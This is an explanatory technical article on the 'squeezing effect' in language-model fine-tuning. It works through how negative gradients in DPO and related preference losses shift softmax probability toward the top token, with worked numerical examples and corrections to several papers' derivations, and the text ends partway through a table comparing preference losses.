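# The squeezing effect: what happens when fine-tuning pushes down responses a language model already finds unlikely

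## What is the squeezing effect?

The squeezing effect can occur when training lowers the probability a language model gives to an already unlikely response. The lost probability moves to the token that was already most likely, and almost every other token loses probability too, including the tokens of good answers. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, of the University of British Columbia, coined the term in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). They wanted to explain why direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way of fitting models to human preferences, makes even the answers people preferred less likely if it runs for long enough.

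### From scores to probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

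$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Probabilities always sum to one, so if one token loses probability, at least one other must gain it. Lowering only the third logit, from 0 to −3, changes the probabilities to about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, and the first two grow by the same factor. A training step moves all the logits at once, and the squeezing effect comes from the changes to the other logits. Lowering one logit alone, which is probably how most people picture making a token less likely, would be fairly harmless.

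A whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gets its probability by multiplication. The model gives the first token some probability, then the second token given the first, and so on:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<l}$ means the tokens before position $l$. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a response with probability 0.01, or a log-probability of about −4.6. Products over a hundred tokens are too small to handle comfortably, so researchers work with the sum of logs. Typical values for a full response run to −100 or lower, and a drop of 10 on this scale means that the response has become about 22,000 times less likely.

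The same sum can score any text, including text the model would almost never write. The model takes the fixed text as input and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it in that text. This is called teacher forcing, and both training methods below depend on it.

### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

After pretraining on a large body of text, developers usually adapt a model in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts with example responses, and gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

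$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

which is just the negative of the response's log-probability ($\theta$ stands for the parameters). Every SFT step therefore pushes some response up. Other responses may lose probability as a result, since the total cannot exceed one, but no response is the target of a downward push.

The next stage often uses comparisons. A person or another AI system compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. The result is a preference pair, which consists of a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to these pairs and then trains the language model to produce responses that receive a high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the need for a separate reward model.

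*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra behind this. RLHF maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and that problem has an exact solution. In the solution, the reward of a response equals $\beta$ times the log of a ratio, namely the trained model's probability for the response over the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to one prompt share that extra term, so it vanishes on subtracting one reward from the other. The resulting loss needs only the probabilities from the two models:

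$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that developers usually take at the end of SFT. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss compares how much the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses have changed from the reference model. It falls as the chosen response's change minus the rejected response's change grows. When the positive constant $\beta$ is larger, the loss flattens out at a smaller difference, so training puts less pressure on the model to drift from the reference.

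The loss depends only on the difference. Suppose the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one at −105, and that after training they are at −110 and −140. Both have become much less likely, but training looks successful if judged by the loss alone, because the gap between them has grown by 25 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.08.

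### Negative gradients, and where the responses come from

A DPO update has two parts. One raises the log-probability of the chosen response, as an SFT step would. The other, a negative gradient, lowers the log-probability of the rejected response and amounts to an SFT step with its sign reversed. Both parts have the same weight, $\beta(1-a)$, where $a$ is the output of the sigmoid. This weight is smaller for pairs that the model already separates well. In the example above, it falls from $0.5\beta$ to roughly $0.08\beta$, but it never reaches zero.

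Negative gradients also occur outside DPO. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) finds them in machine unlearning, which aims to make a model forget something, and in reinforcement learning methods that penalize wrong answers. The thesis contrasts them with ordinary gradient descent, which has a well-defined loss to minimize and known convergence guarantees. Reversing the sign removes both. A log-probability can't exceed zero but can fall without limit, so the downward push has no stopping point on its own.

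How much harm a negative gradient does depends on how likely the model is to produce the response being pushed down, which in turn depends on where that response came from. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy responses come from elsewhere, usually from people or other language models, and are collected in a dataset beforehand. A model is likely to give its own samples a fairly high probability, but it may give very little to someone else's text, however sensible, because an answer can be worded in so many ways. Ren and Sutherland observe that both the chosen and the rejected response in an off-policy pair probably lie in a low-probability region. Much DPO in practice is off-policy, since working from a fixed dataset is a large part of why the method needs little compute.

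### Where did the probability go?

Pal et al., Rafailov et al. and Tajwar et al. reported in 2024 that the chosen and rejected responses both tend to lose probability during DPO. Ren and Sutherland saw the same thing in their own runs. The chosen response rarely loses probability during SFT, so the decline doesn't seem to come from the model being unable to learn the text. The decline was also steeper when the model had more SFT before DPO.

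A gain in some third response could explain why two responses became less likely. Ren and Sutherland therefore tracked a range of other texts, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses, but none of them became more likely during DPO. Probabilities must sum to one, so Ren and Sutherland asked, "where has the probability mass gone?"

The proposed explanation is that the lost probability went to the tokens the model already ranked first. Off-policy DPO applies a strong negative gradient to rejected responses that are already improbable. Under softmax, this update lowers the probability of almost every token and moves it to the most likely one. The tracked texts consisted mostly of other tokens, so their probabilities all fell together. Later scoring showed that the probability of a sequence built from the top-ranked tokens had risen steeply.

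This happens even with the three-token vocabulary from earlier. One gradient step against the third token, with a step size of 1 on the logits, changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02. The middle token loses more than a fifth of its probability even though it was not the target, and the first token gains more than the third loses. Ren and Sutherland prove part of this pattern for a simple softmax classifier, namely that the target's probability always falls and that of the most likely other token always rises. They say the effect can become more complicated in full language models, where upward and downward pushes act together over long sequences.

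Ren was a doctoral student and Sutherland his supervisor when they posted the preprint in July 2024. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025, where it was one of three outstanding papers among 3,704 accepted, according to UBC Computer Science's *Outstanding Paper ICLR 2025* (2025). Ren's thesis followed in September 2025 and extends the account from a single update to the accumulated effect of many. Its slogan is "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." Pushing up many different responses flattens the distribution, whereas pushing down many different responses keeps adding probability to the same few tokens.

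### Squeezing and likelihood displacement

The term likelihood displacement often appears alongside the squeezing effect. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined it in *Unintentional Unalignment* for the fall in the chosen response's probability during preference training. By their definition, it has occurred if the loss decreased but the chosen responses' log-probability, averaged over the dataset, is lower after training than before. The term describes this outcome whatever its cause. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also compared models before and after DPO on held-out test data and found that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses had dropped sharply.

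Displacement is not always bad. Razin and colleagues call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In one of their experiments, they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer the answer "No" to the answer "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

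The squeezing effect is a mechanism by which a negative gradient changes a softmax distribution. It can occur without a chosen response, as in unlearning. It also predicts that the token that was already most likely will gain probability, while likelihood displacement includes no prediction about which token gains. Squeezing may well be one cause of displacement, as Ren and Sutherland propose, but displacement could have others. Razin and colleagues argue that it does, and trace it to similarity between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses.

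Later papers do not always distinguish the squeezing effect from likelihood displacement. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, uses "squeezing effect" for a mechanism and links it to "easy negatives", rejected answers on which the loss is already small but the downward push is still too large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "squeezing effect (also known as likelihood displacement)" and defines it as the unintended fall in the probability of preferred responses. Its theory section returns to the narrower sense and analyses how a negative gradient raises the probability of the most likely wrong class.

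Whether a remedy counts as working can depend on which of the two definitions is used. For example, adding an SFT term to the DPO loss pushes the chosen response's probability back up. On the broad definition, that counts as less squeezing, even if the top-ranked tokens keep gaining probability while everything else loses it. Detecting this requires measuring the top-ranked tokens as well. Luo and colleagues do so in their experiments by plotting the log-probability of the model's most confident response alongside those of the chosen and rejected responses.

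## Why does probability flow to the most likely token?

A gradient step that lowers one token's probability also changes the logits of all the other tokens. The pattern of these changes is visible even in a single update at one position in a text.

### One update on one token

Write $p_i$ for the probability of token $i$ and $y$ for the target, meaning the token that training pushes down. By the definition of softmax,

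$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Raising the target's own logit raises $\log p_y$ at the rate $1 - p_y$. Raising any other logit $z_i$ lowers $\log p_y$ at the rate $p_i$, because it makes the sum larger. A gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ against $\log p_y$ moves each logit in the direction that lowers it, by an amount proportional to these rates:

$$\Delta z_y = -\varepsilon\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\varepsilon\, p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

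In vector form this is $\Delta z = \varepsilon\,(p - e_y)$, where $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 in the target's position and 0 everywhere else. The target's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability. The changes add up to zero (Li, 2025, *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*).

Ren's thesis gives an intuition for the proportional rise. The target's probability is a fraction, and an update can shrink it by making the numerator smaller or the denominator larger. The top token contributes most to the denominator, so raising that token's logit is the most efficient way to make the denominator larger.

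Suppose five tokens, A to E, have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.049 and 0.001, and we push down E with $\varepsilon = 1$. E's logit falls by 0.999, while A's rises by 0.60, B's by 0.25, C's by 0.10 and D's by 0.049. After softmax, the probabilities are about 0.693, 0.204, 0.070, 0.033 and 0.0002. A gained 0.093 but E lost less than 0.001, so more than 99% of A's gain came from B, C and D.

Lowering E's logit by the same 0.999 and leaving the others alone would have moved A from 0.600 to only 0.6004, and B, C and D would have gained slightly too. The squeeze therefore depends on the other logits rising unequally. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) miss this when they derive the effect in *SPS*. They lower only the target's logit and correctly derive that the probabilities of all other tokens rise by the same factor. A sign error in the next step then leads them to conclude that the others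 fall, so their proof does not establish the effect, although the effect is real.

### Which tokens gain

All the untargeted logits rise, yet most of the untargeted tokens in the example lost probability. A token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average, where the average weights each token by its probability. For a small step that average change is

$$\sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j = \varepsilon\,(S - p_y), \qquad S = \sum_j p_j^2$$

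Subtracting it from token $i$'s own change of $\varepsilon p_i$ gives the first-order rule for any token other than the target:

$$\Delta p_i \approx \varepsilon\, p_i\,(p_i + p_y - S)$$

Token $i$ gains probability only if its probability plus the target's exceeds $S$, the sum of all tokens' squared probabilities. $S$ is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. It ranges from $1/V$, when all $V$ tokens are equally likely, to 1, when one token has all the probability.

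YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026; Zhichen Ren, not Yi Ren) published this rule for reinforcement learning in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*. They call the target a peak if its own probability is at least $S$ and a valley if it is lower. Pushing down a peak lets every other token gain probability, since $p_y$ alone reaches the threshold. Pushing down a valley can make other tokens lose probability.

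In the example, $S$ is about 0.435. When E is the target, a token gains only if its probability is above 0.434, and only A's is. The table gives the exact result of one step with $\varepsilon = 1$ against each of three targets.

| Token | Before | After pushing down E | After pushing down B | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.693 | 0.795 | 0.454 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.204 | 0.086 | 0.362 |
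| C | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.049 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.058 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 |

Pushing down A raises the probability of every other token, as most people would expect. B has a quarter of the probability, which may not seem low, but it is still a valley in this distribution, so pushing it down also takes probability from C, D and E. How low a target must be before squeezing starts depends on how peaked the distribution is, so no fixed cutoff separates safe targets from harmful ones.

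The same threshold is also relevant to entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. YSS and colleagues show that, for small steps, penalizing a valley token always lowers entropy, whereas penalizing a peak usually raises it. *STARE* (2026) identifies the exact level of surprisal (the token's negative log-probability) above which penalizing a token lowers entropy and below which it raises entropy. In the example, pushing down E lowers entropy from 1.04 to 0.88, while pushing down A raises it to 1.16.

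Even pushing down A concentrates the probability among the other tokens, raising B's share of it from 62.5% to 66%. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* that one downward step of any strength never increases the entropy of the distribution over the untargeted tokens. For any two untargeted tokens $i$ and $k$, the step multiplies the odds of $i$ over $k$ by $e^{\varepsilon(p_i - p_k)}$, which always favours the likelier one.

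If training keeps pushing down the most likely token, another token eventually becomes the most likely. After two steps against A, the probabilities of A through E are about 0.266, 0.527, 0.143, 0.062 and 0.0011. B, C, D and E are all above where they started, and B is now the most likely token. A third step gives 0.102, 0.712, 0.132, 0.053 and 0.0009, so B gains probability while C, D and E lose it along with A.

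### What Ren and Sutherland prove

Ren and Sutherland work with ratios instead of small changes, so their two guarantees hold for steps of any size. Their model is a softmax classifier with a fixed feature vector $\phi(x)$, so training changes only the last layer. Training with learning rate $\eta$ then updates the logits with a step of size $\varepsilon = |\eta|\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2$, exactly as above.

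Let $\alpha_i$ be token $i$'s new probability divided by its old one. Their ratio formula, rewritten with probabilities, is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j\,\beta_j}, \qquad \beta_j = e^{\Delta z_j - \Delta z_i}$$

Each $\beta_j$ measures token $j$'s logit change relative to token $i$'s. Token $i$ loses probability if the probability-weighted average of the $\beta_j$ is above 1, and gains probability if it is below 1.

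The target's probability must fall because every other logit moves up relative to the target's, which makes every other $\beta_j$ greater than 1. The most likely of the remaining tokens must gain probability. No other logit rises by more than that token's, and the target's logit falls, so no $\beta_j$ is above 1 and at least one is below 1. If the target was itself the top token, the runner-up is guaranteed to gain probability.

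In the paper's wording of the second guarantee, the lost probability is "largely" squeezed into the most likely token, but the proof shows only that this token's probability rises. The appendix also proves that when all tokens start out equally likely, every token except the one pushed down gains the same amount, so in a large vocabulary any single token gets almost none of the lost probability.

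Ren and Sutherland present the rest as trends, and these have different standing:

- In a slightly uneven distribution, likelier tokens tend to gain and less likely ones to lose. They say this might not come with any guarantee. The order is in fact exact, because $\alpha_i$ always increases with $p_i$ among the untargeted tokens. What varies is where the line between gaining and losing falls.
- In a very peaked distribution, all tokens except the top one lose. The appendix argues this by treating the top token's term as the only one that matters.
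- A less likely target makes the squeeze worse. The appendix calls this a general trend and supports it with the simulation below.
- A larger learning rate or a larger feature vector amplifies all of this, since both increase $\varepsilon$.

If the top token has more than $1/\sqrt{3}$ of the probability, about 0.58, then $S$ exceeds the combined probability of any two other tokens. Pushing down any token other than the top one therefore lowers the probability of every token except the top one. Any token that fails the first-order test loses probability at every step size, because the logarithm of the softmax denominator is a convex function of the step size. Each token's log-probability is therefore concave, and a concave curve that starts by falling never rises again.

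A token that passes the test can still lose probability if the step is large enough. Pushing down A with $\varepsilon = 10$ instead of 1 gives A through E probabilities of about 0.003, 0.893, 0.080, 0.023 and 0.0003, so C, D and E end up below where they started, even though all three gained from the smaller step. As the step grows without limit, all the probability goes to the most likely untargeted token. The trend for larger steps is right in that sense, but a larger step can also cause squeezing where a smaller one wouldn't.

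The trend for unlikely targets is only partly right, at least when comparing targets in the same distribution. Under the first-order rule, the bystanders (the tokens that are neither the target nor the top one) do lose more when $p_y$ is smaller. In the table, C drops to 0.070 when the target is E and only to 0.080 when it is B. But the main text of the paper also says that the top token gains more when the target is less likely, and the rule gives the opposite. A gains 0.195 from the push on B and 0.093 from the push on E, since B has more probability to lose. An unlikely target is worse because nearly all of the top token's gain comes from bystanders.

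This explanation covers only the effect of the downward push on the prompt and position where it happens. An upward push on a chosen token at the same position can cancel the rises in the other logits. How far the change spreads to other prompts and responses depends on the layers below the last one.

### The simulation

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the pattern with a classifier that has 50 classes and five features. They set the learning rate to 0.5 in absolute value, generate a random feature vector, and compare the predicted distribution before and after one update. As a baseline, they first run an ordinary upward step on class 21, which raises that class's probability and lowers all the others.

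The first downward step starts from a nearly flat distribution, with each class at a probability of around 0.02. The probability of the target, class 42, falls sharply, and the other 49 classes evenly share what it loses. This is the uniform case from the appendix, where squeezing doesn't occur.

The next two runs use weights that give classes 5 to 11 fairly high probability and the rest very little. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moves its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and leaves the others almost unchanged. Ren and Sutherland compare this with on-policy DPO.

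The next run starts from the same weights and pushes down class 42, which has a probability of only about $10^{-5}$. Class 11 rises a lot and every other class falls heavily, including classes 6, 9 and 10, which gained in the previous run and started out much more likely than most classes. When the target is this unlikely, a class needs a probability of nearly $S$ to gain.

A final run with 1,000 classes shows the same effect, but stronger. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a larger feature vector might be the cause, since it makes the effective step larger. That seems plausible, because the plotted probabilities go down to about $10^{-38}$, compared with $10^{-9}$ for 50 classes, so the logits must have been much further apart. They also argue that squeezing should matter in real language models even at small learning rates, because their vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens. The simulation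 supports this only weakly, since the number of classes doesn't appear in the gain threshold, and a larger vocabulary matters only if it changes the shape of the distribution or the size of the step. The better reason to expect squeezing in language models is that their next-token distributions are often very peaked.

The effective step in these runs was probably also larger than 0.5. If the five features were drawn from a standard normal distribution, which the appendix does not specify, their squared length would average 5 and the step on the logits would be about 2.5. Fine-tuning a language model takes many much smaller steps. The first-order rule is a good guide to each one, and the effect has to build up over many of them.

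### Probability moved and log-probability lost

Squeezing can look mild or severe depending on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 and four others have 0.006, 0.003, 0.0009 and 0.0001. One step with $\varepsilon = 1$ pushing down the last of these raises the top token's probability to about 0.996. This increase is small on the probability scale because the other four tokens had a total of only 0.01 to lose.

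The step lowers each of the three bystanders' log-probability by about 0.98, making each about 2.7 times less likely, and lowers the target's by nearly 2. Further steps of the same size have about the same effect. After ten steps, the bystanders are roughly 20,000 times less likely than at the start, while the top token's log-probability has risen by at most 0.01.

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a good answer that uses a bystander token at some position loses the full 0.98 there, no matter how little probability moved. The log-probability of fixed texts can therefore keep falling during training long after the distribution has almost stopped changing by other measures.

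This makes a simulation by Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, easy to misread. They repeat Ren and Sutherland's runs to test a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the update and shrinks it when the target is already very unlikely. They report that for the low-probability target, the ungated update causes extreme squeezing and "effectively freezes", with a $\Delta_{\max}$ of about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. They don't define $\Delta_{\max}$, but it is presumably the largest change in any class's probability.

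If so, the number doesn't show that the update had stopped working. The update would produce a change of a few millionths if the top class already held all but a few millionths of the probability. The starting distribution must then have been much more peaked than Ren and Sutherland's, where the top class's probability rose visibly. The bystanders could still have lost as much log-probability as in the example above, but Mouiche and Bahi do not report log-probabilities for this run.

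Their account of the gate has a related problem. They write that a gate value of about 0.38 keeps the update effective while preventing collapse. Multiplying a step by 0.38 can't unfreeze it, but it can reduce the damage. In the example with the 0.99 token, a step of 0.38 lowers each bystander's log-probability by about 0.37 instead of 0.98. That is a reasonable argument for gating, but it depends on the ungated update being too strong, not frozen.

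### The form of the penalty

So far the penalty has been on $\log p_y$, as in DPO. Training could instead penalize the probability $p_y$ itself, or use the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1 - p_y)$, an older way of discouraging unwanted tokens. By the chain rule, all three change the logits in the same direction, $p - e_y$, and differ only in the size of the change. The table gives the strength of each penalty relative to the one on $\log p_y$.

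| Quantity to minimize | Relative strength | Target at 0.60 | Target at 0.25 | Target at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log p_y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $p_y$ | $p_y$ | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| $-\log(1-p_y)$ | $p_y/(1-p_y)$ | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

For likely targets, the three are comparable. For unlikely targets, the second and third almost vanish, while the first stays strong. One step with $\varepsilon = 1$ to lower $\log p_y$ for token E raised A's probability from 0.600 to 0.693, but the same step to lower $p_y$ would raise it only to 0.6001.

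Li's formula for the overall length of the logit update under the first penalty is $\varepsilon\sqrt{1 - 2p_y + S}$. As the target's probability approaches zero, this tends to $\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + S}$, and it reaches its maximum of $\varepsilon\sqrt{2}$ when another token has all the probability. The update is therefore largest when there is least to gain from pushing the target down further. Li describes the dependence on probability as self-regulating because updates shrink once a model is confident in the token it has chosen. This holds when training rewards a likely token, but when training penalizes an unlikely one, the update does not shrink as that token's probability approaches zero.

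DPO's weight $\beta(1-a)$ shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, not as the rejected response becomes less likely. If both responses lose log-probability together, the gap can stay modest, and DPO then keeps pushing the rejected response down strongly.

Papers on reinforcement learning do not always distinguish between penalizing $p_y$ and penalizing $\log p_y$. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce the squeezing effect with the $p_y$ form, in which another token's logit rises in proportion to $p_y$ times that token's probability. One of their appendix derivations uses the correct gradient for $\log p_y$. In the next, they set out to minimize $\log p_y$ but give the gradient of $p_y$, and conclude that redistribution stops once the error token has become unlikely, although with the correct gradient it continues.

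The correction strengthens Wang and colleagues' broader worry about valid but unlikely tokens. They argue that penalizing an error gives such tokens a negligible lift. These tokens' logits do rise slightly, but their probabilities fall when the error is itself unlikely. In the five-token example, a token with almost no probability would lose about 37% of that probability in the step against E.

The $p_y$ form appears in this literature because common reinforcement learning algorithms optimize the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it, and the gradient of this ratio is proportional to the gradient of $p_y$. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the squeeze this way and finds that the top-ranked alternative gets the largest logit increase. This holds under either form because the extra factor, $p_y$, is the same for all alternatives. But the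 ratio resets to 1 with each new batch of samples, so a low $p_y$ doesn't by itself weaken the push on a sampled token, though it does make the token less likely to be sampled again.

A penalty that fades squeezes the bystanders just as much for a given reduction in the target's probability, because all three penalties move the logits in the same direction and small steps take the distribution along the same path. When the top token has nearly all the probability, halving the target's probability lowers every bystander's by about 29% under any of the three. For a target at 0.001, this takes steps that add up to about 0.35 with the penalty on $\log p_y$ and about 500 with the other two. In practice, the other two stop early on the path, whereas the penalty on $\log p_y$ keeps moving the distribution along it.

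## How does pushing down one response change the others?

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt and response, so a training step that lowers the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of other texts. Ren and Sutherland split this change into three factors: the push on the trained example, the similarity between the trained input and the affected one, and a correction that keeps the probabilities summing to one. The same formula applies whether the step pushes the trained response up or down.

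### The influence decomposition

Suppose a classifier takes one step of gradient descent on an input $x_u$ with label $y_u$, and we want to know how its prediction on another input $x_o$ changes. (The subscripts stand for "updating" and "observing".) The step changes the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u)$. If it is small, the log-probabilities at $x_o$ change by their own gradient times this amount. Parameters affect probabilities only through the logits, so the chain rule splits both gradients there:

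$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta\; \underbrace{\nabla_z \log \pi(x_o)}_{A}\; \underbrace{\nabla_\theta z(x_o)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_u)^\top}_{K}\; \underbrace{\nabla_z \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u)}_{G} \;+\; O(\eta^2)$$

That is the whole proof, apart from the error term, which stays small as long as the gradients of the logits are bounded.

$G$ is the residual, which for cross-entropy loss equals $p(x_u) - e_{y_u}$, the current prediction minus the label. An ordinary gradient step moves the logits in the direction of $-G$, while a negative gradient moves them in the direction of $+G$, which produces squeezing at a single position.

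$K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, a $V \times V$ matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how far a push on logit $j$ at $x_u$ moves logit $i$ at $x_o$. This entry is large when the two logits depend on the same parameters in similar ways.

The matrix $A = I - \mathbf{1}\,p(x_o)^\top$ subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities at $x_o$, from every logit change. In the single-position case, a token gained probability only if its logit change exceeded this average. Adding the same number to all logits leaves softmax unchanged, so only differences from the average affect the probabilities.

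When training changes only the last layer, $K$ is the inner product of the two feature vectors, $\phi(x_o)\cdot\phi(x_u)$, times the identity matrix. When $x_o = x_u$, this inner product is the squared length of the feature vector, which is why the effective step size in the single-position analysis included that squared length.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most language model training uses optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient and carry over momentum from earlier steps. Ren mentions that the framework might be extended to include momentum.

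### What learning a 4 does to a 9

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the three factors with LeNet, a small image classifier, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They take one deliberately large training step on an image of a 4. This raises the probability of the label 4 on another image of a 4, but also on an image of a 9, where that label is wrong. Almost nothing changes on an image of a 0.

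The residual is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes mainly from $K$. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, and the network's gradients for a 9 are closer to those for a 4. Training on one input therefore pushes the predictions for similar inputs in the same direction, whether or not that suits their own labels.

Over many steps, these side effects add up. Training on 9s keeps raising the probability of the label 9 for images of 4s, so the average prediction for a 4 develops a bump at 9. The same happens with 5 and 3, and with 8 and 5. Ren notes that the bumps gradually disappear as training converges.

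### From labels to whole responses

The analogy with a classifier still holds for a response, even though the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. Teacher forcing fixes those earlier tokens, so the prompt and the response can be treated as a single input, $\chi = [x; y]$. A causal mask blocks each position from using later tokens, including the one it predicts, so the network can compute the logits for all positions in one pass. Each position then works like a separate classification problem with shared parameters.

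The loss on a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is the gradient. For the $m$-th token of an observed response, a training step on a response of $L$ tokens gives

$$[\Delta \log \pi(\chi_o)]_m = -\eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} A_m(\chi_o)\, K_{m,l}(\chi_o, \chi_u)\, G_l(\chi_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

Training on each token of one response affects the prediction of every token in the observed response. The change in the observed response's log-probability is the sum of the changes in log-probability of its actual token at each position $m$. Two responses of 100 tokens each have 10,000 token pairs, so even a weak influence per pair can produce a large total.

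The kernel now depends on the responses as well as the prompts, so the formula can compare two answers to the same question. Texts can count as similar for reasons a reader would not expect. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on several kinds of text, including rewordings written by ChatGPT, and found that ChatGPT's texts strongly influenced one another regardless of their meaning. They suspect the cause is the habitual phrases that these texts share.

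The formula applies only when the model scores fixed texts. When the model generates text freely, changing one early token can lead to a context that appears in neither response.

### Two opposed pushes in DPO

A DPO step trains on two responses at once, so the formula gets two residuals with opposite signs:

$$[\Delta \log \pi(\chi_o)]_m = -\eta\, A_m(\chi_o) \Big[\sum_l K_{m,l}(\chi_o, \chi_u^+)\, G_l^+ \;-\; \sum_l K_{m,l}(\chi_o, \chi_u^-)\, G_l^-\Big] + O(\eta^2)$$

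$$G_l^{\pm} = \beta(1-a)\,\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \chi_u^{\pm})_l - e_{y_l^{\pm}}\big)$$

The weight $\beta(1-a)$ comes from differentiating the DPO loss. The log-sigmoid contributes $1-a$, and the constant in front of the log-probabilities contributes $\beta$. Ren and Sutherland describe $a$ as belonging to a token, but it depends on the probabilities of both complete responses. Ren's thesis therefore treats the weight as one number per pair of responses. Every token of the rejected response gets the same weight, including tokens that would be good in the chosen one.

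Let $g$ be the gap that DPO widens, meaning the chosen response's change in log-probability from the reference model minus the rejected response's change. Slightly increasing $\beta$ weakens the update only once $\beta g$ passes about 1.28, which requires a gap of about 13 when $\beta = 0.1$. This condition is stricter than the one given by Ren and Sutherland, who write that a larger $\beta$ weakens the update once $g$ is positive.

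The weight also falls rather slowly, and at $a = 0.8$ it is still 40% of its starting value. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* attributes the problem with easy negatives to pairs with $a$ between roughly 0.8 and 0.99.

The two pushes partly cancel where the chosen and rejected responses share the same preceding text, because the predicted distribution is then the same for both and drops out of the difference. This leaves an upward push on the chosen token's logit and an equal downward push on the rejected token's, with no change to any other logit.

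In the earlier distribution, A has probability 0.60, B 0.25, C 0.10, D 0.049 and E 0.001. If C is the chosen token and E the rejected one, a paired step with $\varepsilon = 1$ changes A to about 0.51, B to 0.21 and C to 0.23. The top token, A, loses probability, whereas pushing down E alone raised it to 0.69.

Two complete responses soon diverge. In Ren's example, one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe". If each word is one token, the upward and downward pushes on "I" cancel completely. At the second word, the preceding text is still the same, so the only movement is upward for "think" and downward for "don't". From the third word on, the contexts differ, and the downward push can squeeze again to the extent that their features or predictions differ.

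### Other preference losses

Several methods related to DPO use the same two directions with different weights. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) penalizes the squared distance between the gap $g$ and a fixed target. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) pushes the log-probabilities of the two responses apart until they differ by a margin $\delta$, and adds an SFT term on a reference response. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) sets a separate target for each response, a gain of $\kappa/2$ in log-probability relative to the reference model for the chosen one and a loss of $\kappa/2$ for the rejected one.

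Differentiating the losses gives the weights below. Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities relative to the reference model, so $g = r^+ - r^-$.

| Loss | Upward weight on chosen | Downward weight on rejected | Where the downward push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta(1-a)$ | $\beta(1-a)$ | Nowhere, it only fades |
| IPO | $1/\beta - 2g$ | $1/\beta - 2g$ | At $g = 1/(2\beta)$, then it reverses |
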